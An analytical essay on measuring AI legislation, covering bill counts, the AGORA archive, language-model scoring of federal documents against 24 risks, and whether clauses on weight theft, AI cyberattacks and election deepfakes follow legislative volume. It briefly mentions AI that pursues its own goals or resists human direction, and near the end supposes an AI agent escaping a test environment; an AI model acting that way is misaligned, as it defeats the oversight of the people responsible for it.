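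Narrower definitions produce much smaller totals. NCSL counted 589 bills on private-sector AI in 2025, up from 86 in 2023, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* lists only 210 bills from 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI, 20 of which had become law or at least passed the legislature. Counts for 2025 can therefore range from 1,200 state AI bills to the 20 that could affect AI companies and had at least passed the legislature.

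### Congress and other countries

Congress passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than the legislature of any other country in the G20, according to Stanford HAI.

| Country | AI-related laws passed, 2016–2025 |
|---|---|
| United States (federal) | 25 |
| South Korea | 17 |
| France | 10 |
| Japan | 10 |
| Italy | 9 |
| Britain | 6 |
| China | 1 |

Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) explains how Digital Policy Alert collects the data. The researchers search legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", analyse the legal texts with AI and check the results by hand. They count each law once, however many AI provisions it has, and leave out bills that have not passed.

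China's total of one understates its AI rules. It leaves out the CAC's binding measures because no legislature passed them. The ranking also has no separate entry for the EU, whose AI Act applies in France, Italy and Germany.

The American figure depends heavily on the unit counted. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analyses 147 AI enactments by Congress between January 2020 and March 2025, almost six times Stanford's total over a period about half as long. Most of the 147 come from National Defense Authorization Acts, the long yearly laws that set policy for the armed forces. If one of these acts contained twelve separate sections on AI, it would add one law to Stanford's count and could add twelve enactments to the Observatory's.

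Both figures exclude bills that Congress did not pass. Few of the 147 enactments place concrete requirements on AI systems. Most commission studies or assessments of AI's effects, fund research, bring experts together or order officials to write further policies. For example, one requires the Coast Guard to assess unmanned vessels regularly, and another allows grants for teaching young cadets subjects such as AI.

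Federal agencies and the president also make AI rules. Stanford HAI counts 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, compared with one in 2016. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), gave 59 for 2024 and 25 for 2023. The total includes executive orders, and 28 of the 58 regulations came from the Executive Office of the President. A high count can reflect a government that is reducing regulation, because President Trump's orders against state AI laws and to remove barriers to AI development both count as AI regulations. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule is also counted.

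### How the AGORA archive chooses its documents

The 147 enactments come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive. Researchers at Georgetown and Purdue launched it in July 2024 with several hundred documents. It holds laws, regulations, standards and similar texts, proposed and in force, and analysts keep adding more.

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, defines the archive's scope as documents that "directly and substantively" address the development, deployment or use of AI. Passing mentions of AI and statements in a bill's congressional findings do not qualify a document, and general laws that predate modern machine learning are out of scope. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is therefore not in the archive, although a regulation that applied it to racially discriminatory AI could be.

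Each document then goes through several steps:

1. A screener decides whether the document is in scope.
2. If the document is a "package" with AI provisions scattered among unrelated ones, such as a defence authorisation act, staff divide it into separate entries, often one for each section.
3. An annotator reads each entry and decides which of 77 tags apply, such as "bias" or "harm to physical health".
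4. A second annotator reviews the whole entry and discusses any disagreement with the first.

Arnold and colleagues tested the tags by giving 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the pairs averaged 0.83. Scores for individual tags ranged from 0.43 to 1, so some tags are much more reliable than others.

AGORA's sample of the world's AI rules leans towards recent American law and policy, and many documents within its scope are still missing, as its managers acknowledge in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. At launch, it covered US federal law most deeply and, among other countries, focused particularly on China, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Know more about AI policy*.

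### Scoring a thousand documents with a language model

AGORA's tags cover broad subjects such as security and bias. To get more detail, the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA, scored the archive's documents against a list of 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to the welfare of AI systems.

The researchers used a language model because people would have taken far too long to read every document 24 times. They first had five models and six human reviewers classify the same six documents, according to CSET. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best among the models, and the researchers used it to classify over 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced that they had expanded the project to more than 1,000 documents by April 2026.

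The model gives each document one of three scores for each risk:

- 1, no coverage: the document does not mention the risk.
- 2, minimal coverage: it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures against it.
- 3, good coverage: it sets out measures against the risk with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph.

A bill that told an agency to "consider the security of AI systems" would score 2 for system security. If it also required a yearly attempt to break into each system, and named who must run the test and fix any flaws, it could score 3.

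To cover a risk, a document has to address the risk itself. A bill that creates an AI committee, for instance, does not cover "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document contains general language about governance. In an earlier page, *AI Governance Map*, the initiative told readers not to rely on the finding that governance failure was among the most covered risks, because the model could not identify that category well enough.

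The check against human readers was also small, with six documents and 24 risks giving only 144 scores per reader. That may be enough to choose the best of five models, but a rare risk might not have appeared in any of the six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, based on AGORA as it stood on 23 March 2026, says that a systematic validation study is still under way and that the patterns should be treated as indicative.

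Most of the scored documents are American, and most of those are federal. The vast majority are "hard law", the project's term for texts that create legally enforceable obligations, but this category includes bills. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 43 per cent of the hard-law documents have been enacted, 46 per cent are defunct, and the rest are proposals.

### What 684 federal documents cover

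In September 2026, Hung and colleagues used these scores to study American federal policy. They selected the 684 federal documents whose last major event, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They also compared the coverage of economic sectors with experts' views of which sectors are most vulnerable.

The study measures coverage in two ways. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, which means a score of 2 or 3. Depth is the share of those mentions that score 3:

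- breadth = documents that mention the risk ÷ 684
- depth = documents with good coverage ÷ documents that mention the risk

Of the 684 documents, 332 mention the system security risk, a breadth of 48.5 per cent. Of those 332, 73 have good coverage, a depth of 22.0 per cent. Multiplying breadth by depth gives the share of all documents with good coverage, which is 10.7 per cent.

| Risk category | Mentions | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth | Good coverage as share of all 684 |
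|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% | 9.1% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% | 7.3% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% | 5.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% | 7.0% |
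| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% | 1.5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% | 0.1% |

More federal documents mention system security than any of the other 23 risks, but it ranks only 17th for depth among the 23 risks that any document mentions. (No document mentions the welfare of AI systems.) Cyberattacks and weapons rank third for depth, although only about one document in six mentions them. A document that mentions cyberattacks or weapons is about twice as likely to propose detailed measures against them as a document that mentions system security is to propose detailed measures on that risk.

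A risk can have low depth even when Congress and federal agencies have written a good deal about it. System security has 73 documents with good coverage, more than the 48 on cyberattacks and weapons, but its depth is low because another 259 documents mention it only briefly.

The highest depth figure is 44.7 per cent, for exposure to toxic content (17 of 38 documents). The figure for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI agents interact, means very little because only nine documents mention them. If the model had given a second document a 3, depth would have doubled from 11 to 22 per cent.

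Over-scoring could overstate breadth and understate depth. Suppose that 66 of the 259 brief mentions of system security were mistakes and all 73 high scores were right. The true number of mentions would be 266, so breadth would fall from 48.5 to 38.9 per cent and depth would rise from 22.0 to 27.4 per cent. System security would still have the greatest breadth in the table by a wide margin, but smaller gaps, such as the one between 123 mentions of dangerous capabilities and 112 of cyberattacks and weapons, could easily be due to errors.

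The categories also overlap, because one document can mention several risks. The mentions of system security, disinformation, dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and multi-agent risks add up to 706, more than the number of documents in the study.

The study's appendix appears to swap the definitions of two categories. The definition printed under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" describes cyber weapons and weapons of mass harm, while the one under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" describes cheating, blackmail and impersonation. The figures here follow the labels, which have the same counts in the study's main table. Following the printed definitions would put mentions of cyberattacks and weapons at 160 instead of 112. The swap is probably a printing error, but if the language model used the swapped definitions, the two sets of counts would be reversed as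 well.

### Where weight theft, AI attacks and election deepfakes fit

None of the 24 categories is specific to the theft of model weights, cyberattacks that an AI carries out on its own, or deepfakes meant to sway an election. Each of these risks falls under one or more broader categories.

| Risk | Category that fits best | What else that category contains | Other categories that may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
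| Weight theft | AI system security | Tampering with a model's behaviour, data breaches, flaws in chips and software tools | Privacy, which includes the loss of confidential intellectual property |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous capabilities | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, persuasion | AI pursuing its own goals; multi-agent risks |
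| Election deepfake | Disinformation and influence at scale | Mass surveillance, automated censorship, foreign propaganda in text | Fraud and manipulation, which includes impersonation; false information; pollution of the information ecosystem |

If the model scored every document on weight theft under system security, at most 332 of the 684 documents mention it and at most 73 cover it in detail. The true numbers could be far lower, because the category also includes documents on other subjects, such as a bill about protecting military drones from hackers. These upper limits are also uncertain, because a rule that restricts the export of weights might not count as system security, since an export does not involve a break-in. The model might instead have placed it under "competitive dynamics", the category for races between companies or states.

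Autonomous attacks are harder to locate because the category for cyberattacks and weapons covers people who use AI to cause harm. An attack that nobody ordered fits better under dangerous capabilities or under AI that pursues its own goals. Between 123 and 235 documents mention cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, or both. The lower figure assumes the two groups overlap as much as possible, and the higher figure assumes they don't overlap. Either group could include documents that deal only with biological weapons.

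The disinformation category includes attempts to manipulate political processes, so a bill on deepfakes of candidates belongs there. A bill on foreign governments that use AI to watch dissidents also belongs there. A bill against fake sexual images of a politician would instead come under the fraud and manipulation category, which covers humiliating and sexual imagery.

The study therefore supports comparisons only between broad subjects. Federal documents mention the security of AI systems about two and a half times as often as disinformation and influence at scale, and three times as often as cyberattacks and weapons, but they less often follow a mention with detailed measures. The study does not show whether federal documents cover weight theft more than election deepfakes. That comparison would require searching the documents for terms such as "model weights" and "candidate", then reading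 each passage.

A high coverage score also does not mean that a document imposes an enforceable duty. A detailed voluntary handbook could score 3 for system security, while California's short but enforceable clause on unreleased weights might score only 2 if scored on its own. The scores also do not distinguish enacted documents from proposals.

The study excludes state laws, including SB 53 and all those on election deepfakes. Its cut-off date of 20 January 2026 also excludes Executive Order 14409, the AI Kill Switch Act and every federal response to the Hugging Face intrusion. Congress and federal agencies wrote the nine documents on multi-agent risks at least six months before that intrusion.

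## Whether the spread of clauses follows the volume of legislation

One simple theory is that the more AI laws a legislature passes, the more likely it is to address new risks such as stolen model weights, AI cyberattacks and election deepfakes. If so, a map of AI bills also shows roughly which legislatures have codified these risks.

### The argument from volume

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

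1. Some jurisdictions produce far more AI documents than others.
2. Roughly the same share of those documents deals with a given risk everywhere.
3. A document that deals with the risk does about as much in one jurisdiction as in another.
4. The jurisdictions with the most documents therefore have the most clauses, and the map of clauses mirrors the map of legislative activity.

Premise 1 is true, but a state's rank depends on whether the count covers active bills or signed laws, and on when it was made. On 18 September 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, ranked California first and Illinois second for active AI bills, but 12th and 34th for AI bills signed into law so far that year. California's governor signed SB 53 eleven days later. Stanford's count for the whole year ranked California first for new AI laws.

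Premise 2 does not hold even within the United States. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 by topic. About half of the bills in Congress concerned AI task forces, compared with about a quarter of state bills. Synthetic content and generative AI were the subject of about 19 per cent of bills in Congress and 32 per cent of state bills. A hundred extra state bills would therefore probably contain more deepfake clauses than a hundred extra bills in Congress.

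Premise 3 is the weakest. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, used a language model, with human checks, to classify a sample of 3,124 state AI bills by what they do. They found that one in four, or nearly 800, only sets up a task force, study or report and creates no substantive policy. Our World in Data gives a similar warning about its count of national laws, because one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones.

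The number of definitions also doesn't show whether any are binding. In the sample that Schwab and colleagues mapped, Britain and Japan each have six definitions of general-purpose AI or a similar term, none of them in binding law. South Korea has four, but at least one is in binding law.

### Two invented countries

Norland and Sutland are invented countries. Norland has 600 AI documents, and 30 of them (5 per cent) address the theft of model weights. Three of those 30 are statutes that provide for an inspector and a fine, and the other 27 are failed bills and reports. Sutland has 20 AI documents, and the 10 that address such theft (50 per cent) are all voluntary guides.

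| Measure | Norland | Sutland | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that address weight theft | 30 | 10 | Norland |
| Share of all AI documents | 5% | 50% | Sutland |
| Enforceable duties | 3 | 0 | Norland |

Sutland's rate is ten times Norland's, but Norland has the higher raw count because it has thirty times as many documents. Norland's count would still be higher if all 20 of Sutland's documents addressed weight theft. The number of enforceable duties cannot be worked out from either the rate or the raw count. If four of Sutland's ten guides were statutes instead, Sutland would lead by four duties to three, but the first two rows of the table would not change.

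The raw count is useful to someone looking for wording to borrow, and the rate to someone studying a government's priorities. A developer's lawyer mainly needs to know about the enforceable duties.

### Real counts

The table compares Stanford HAI's count of national AI laws from 2016 to 2025 with enforceable safety duties for frontier models at the end of 2026.

| Country | AI-related laws | Enforceable frontier safety duty in force? |
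|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | 25 | No |
| South Korea | 17 | Yes, though no model met its conditions at the start |
| France | 10 | Yes, through the EU AI Act |
| Japan | 10 | No |
| Italy | 9 | Yes, through the EU AI Act |
| Britain | 6 | No |
| China | 1 | No, though its content rules are enforceable |

The country with the most AI laws has no such duty. France and Italy have one because of a single EU law, which the count leaves out.

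How closely frontier statutes follow the volume of AI legislation across American states depends on the tracker. California, which has a frontier statute, leads Stanford's count of enacted AI laws. Maryland, Virginia and Utah come next but have no frontier statutes, while New York and Illinois have them despite passing fewer AI laws. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* (2025) counts "major actions", which include regulations and executive orders. It lists 38 for California, 16 for Texas, 15 each for Illinois and New York, and 14 for Utah, so all three states with frontier statutes are near the top.

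The volume of legislation explains even less about the spread of election-deepfake laws. In Pham and colleagues' sample, all 50 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced at least one bill on synthetic content or generative AI. By June 2026, 31 states had a law on election deepfakes, so a state does not need an unusually active legislature to pass one.

### Copying between states

States can also take clauses from each other. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the convergence between the New York and California laws as overwhelming. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, reproduces California's text, according to IAPP, although most of the other frontier bills introduced in 2026 add their own provisions. Engine, which represents start-ups, describes the California and New York acts as a shared template that Illinois then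 adopted.

Copying weakens any statistical test of the argument from volume, because the three acts are not independent results.

Researchers have found little copying in AI bills generally. Pham and colleagues compared their 1,804 bills with three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators. The software compared sentences of at least ten words and scored how closely they matched. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten of the template's sentences matched its text by 80 per cent or more. At most 25 bills passed, or 1.4 per cent:

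- 12 resembled a civil rights template from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law;
- 9 resembled one that the human resources company Workday reportedly promoted;
- 4 resembled one from the American Legislative Exchange Council.

This does not rule out copying of frontier laws. The sample ends five months before California enacted SB 53, and the test looked only for text from those three templates. It would also miss ideas that legislators borrowed but reworded. Copying does happen elsewhere in AI policy. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) shows that West Virginia's and Utah's school guidance share passages with a template from the group TeachAI.

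Ideas can spread quickly without identical wording. Two states, California and New York, enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Tech Policy Press reports that fourteen more states, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control, enacted such laws or similar ones in 2026.

CSIS compared nine frontier frameworks, including state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments, and attributed their similarity to a small circle of people and companies. Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another working group and co-wrote the expert report that preceded SB 53. The same few developers lobbied in each place. CSIS therefore doubted that the EU had simply exported its rules, and traced the compute threshold in most of the state bills to President Biden's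 2023 executive order.

### Existing tools and political priorities

Governments often regulate AI by extending their existing powers and habits. China's internet regulator controlled online content before it regulated chatbots. American states already required campaigns to disclose who had paid for an advertisement, so requiring an AI label was a small addition. Hung and colleagues see a similar pattern in federal documents, where risks that fit established categories, such as privacy and system security, tend to appear more often than risks from interacting AI agents.

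A rule built on existing tools may still not last. The United States added model weights to its well-developed system of export controls in 2025, but the next administration never enforced the clause and later repealed it.

That reversal suggests the influence of political priorities, which can change the content of rules without changing their number. Stanford HAI's count of federal AI regulations barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although a new administration moved policy towards deregulation.

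Research on American states also suggests that politics and economic conditions affect both the amount and the type of AI legislation. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found less AI policymaking where unemployment and inflation were rising. In the podcast *Making AI policy*, Grossmann reports Parinandi's finding that party alignments and institutional capacity shape whether states adopt consumer-protection or economic-development policies. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with AI committees, which are not necessarily the 31 with deepfake laws. It also cites research that states with committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. Committees may lead to these laws, or legislatures already interested in AI may create both.

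### Local developers and public incidents

California acted first partly because AI developers are located there. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* quotes Politico's description of SB 53 as "the result of months of intense discussions" with the AI industry. The companies were close to California's legislators and had a strong reason to take part in those discussions.

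Where developers are based explains much less of the difference between countries. Schwab and colleagues classify the EU as a jurisdiction without a frontier developer, yet it has the strongest enforceable duties. Many of China's leading developers publish their model weights, which may be one reason its regulators have written much less about weight theft than about content.

Incidents explain the timing of a rule better than its strength. Only five states had election deepfake laws before 2024, and 15 more took up similar measures that year, according to Stanford HAI. The fake Biden robocall came in January 2024, but 2024 was also a presidential election year, so it is hard to separate the effect of the call from that of the election.

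Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release, according to CSIS, but the resulting executive order made the process voluntary. In China, the OpenClaw agent led to warnings and guidance within weeks, but no new binding rule specifically for agents.

### Does coverage match expert concern?

Hung and colleagues tested whether the sectors most exposed to AI risks receive the most attention, as they would if documents followed risk rather than the volume of legislation. They compared the 684 federal documents with ratings from 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds. The experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors was to each of 24 AI risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

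The comparison works as follows for each pair of a sector and a risk:

- vulnerability = (expert rating − 1) ÷ 4, which gives a number from 0 to 1;
- sector share = documents that mention both the risk and the sector ÷ all documents that mention the risk;
- divergence = vulnerability − sector share.

The experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and manipulation, a vulnerability score of 1. Only 20 per cent of the documents that mention this risk also mention finance, so the divergence is 0.8. Finance received the top median rating for 17 of the 24 risks and had the widest overall mismatch. Public administration appears in more than half of the documents in every broad risk area, although the experts gave it a median rating above 4 for only three risks.

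Another version of the measure takes account of detail by replacing the sector share with the square root of the product of that share and an adjusted measure of depth. If 40 per cent of the documents on finance and fraud had detailed measures, for example, the adjusted depth would be 0.46. Coverage would then be √(0.20 × 0.46), or about 0.30, and the divergence would fall to 0.70. Coverage can therefore look better on this measure even when most documents mention the sector only briefly.

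The scores are useful for ranking sectors, but they do not measure how much law is missing. A sector rated 5 could reach zero divergence on the simpler measure only if every document about the risk mentioned that sector. A law on AI impersonation in dating scams would increase finance's divergence if it did not mention banks. The researchers warn that vulnerability and document share are different kinds of quantity.

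The study casts doubt on volume as an explanation for which risks receive attention. It checked the same documents for all 24 risks, and far more documents mention system security than risks between agents. Experts agreed that several sectors were also highly vulnerable to risks between agents. But the study covers only one national government, so it cannot show whether governments with more documents also cover more risks.

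### Many mentions, few enforceable rules

In 2026 one analyst scored 21 prominent instruments on how they addressed 29 risks. The sample included the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A score of 0 meant the instrument did not mention the risk, 1 meant it mentioned the risk without operative provisions, 2 meant it set specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 meant it backed its provisions with enforcement or oversight, such as audits, penalties or licensing.

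The mean over all 609 pairs of an instrument and a risk was 0.64 out of 3. The analyst then grouped the risks into eight areas:

| Score for an instrument in one area | Share of the 168 results |
|---|---|
| 0: not mentioned | 58% |
| 1: mentioned only | 30% |
| 2: provisions | 10% |
| 3: provisions with enforcement | 2% |

The top score went to only about three of the 168 results. Almost all the enforcement was in two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

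The scores are one analyst's judgements, although the analyst published the passages behind them. The analyst chose the instruments partly for their prominence, and a company's policy counts as much in the average as an EU statute. A low average can also be misleading. A law that dealt perfectly with the theft of model weights, and with nothing else, would score 3 for one risk and 0 for the other 28, for a mean of about 0.1.

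Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on 22 topics in a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. For each country, they answered up to ten yes-or-no questions per topic, using public evidence up to 31 August. They then put each country in one of five tiers per topic and described the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements". More than half of the countries reached the top two tiers for laws, policies and ethical rules, but only about a quarter did so for reporting incidents and near misses.

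Part of that gap comes from the criteria. A country can reach the second-highest tier for laws if it has submitted a dedicated AI bill to its legislature and a regulator has held a meeting about a particular AI product. To reach the same tier for incident reporting, it needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of handling an actual incident. The gap of more than 25 percentage points would probably be smaller if the top tiers for laws also required a law in force.

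Qiao and colleagues also credit France, Germany and Italy with EU rules, so one EU duty can count three times. Documents they did not find may still exist. They assign tiers by whether particular arrangements are present, not by how many laws there are, so their results cannot confirm the argument from volume either.

### Where the three studies agree and clash

All three studies found that governments and companies name risks more often than they write detailed or enforceable rules about them. For each of the 24 risks, fewer than half of the federal documents that mentioned it covered it in detail. In the 21 instruments, nearly nine in ten of the grouped results were no mention or a bare mention. Many of the 24 countries had general AI rules but no working system for reporting incidents.

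The 21 scored instruments and the federal documents differ in which risks receive the most attention. Among the 21 instruments, alignment and control, which includes AI that resists human direction, had the highest average score of the eight areas, at 1.04. Yet under 6 per cent of the federal documents mention AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. The choice of documents probably explains much of the difference. The 21 instruments include the safety policies of companies that study such behaviour, while many of the federal documents are separate sections of defence bills.

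The country assessment also looks more favorable than the 21-instrument scoring because it requires far less. A few relevant rules and some regulatory action can earn a country a good score on laws, but an instrument needs provisions on many separate risks to get a high average.

### A gap, or a risk that general law covers?

A risk may have few clauses because nobody has dealt with it or because older laws already cover it. These two cases cannot be reliably distinguished using any of the three studies. The archive behind the federal study usually leaves out general laws, Qiao and colleagues do not count general cybersecurity or data-protection rules, and the 21 instruments are nearly all specific to AI.

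Financial fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and banks already have many duties to detect it. The lack of AI documents that mention finance is therefore weak evidence of a gap, despite the experts' high ratings. Existing banking rules may still miss new problems, such as a lending system whose decisions nobody can explain.

A better test is whether an existing law puts a duty on someone who could prevent the harm.

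| Risk | What general law often covers | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Prosecution of the thief | A duty on the developer to keep weights secure |
| AI cyberattacks | People who use AI to break into computers | Attacks that nobody intended |
| Election deepfakes | Defamation, fraud and some illegal calls | Removal before people vote |

Incident reporting also needs checking country by country. If an AI agent copies personal data from a hospital, a general data-breach law may require a report even where no AI law does. If the agent escapes from a test environment but is stopped before it reaches any personal data, the same law would probably not apply.

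*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes Britain as relying on existing sectoral regulators. The absence of a special AI clause may not matter much within those regulators' fields, but it leaves a gap for frontier models, which none of them supervises as such.
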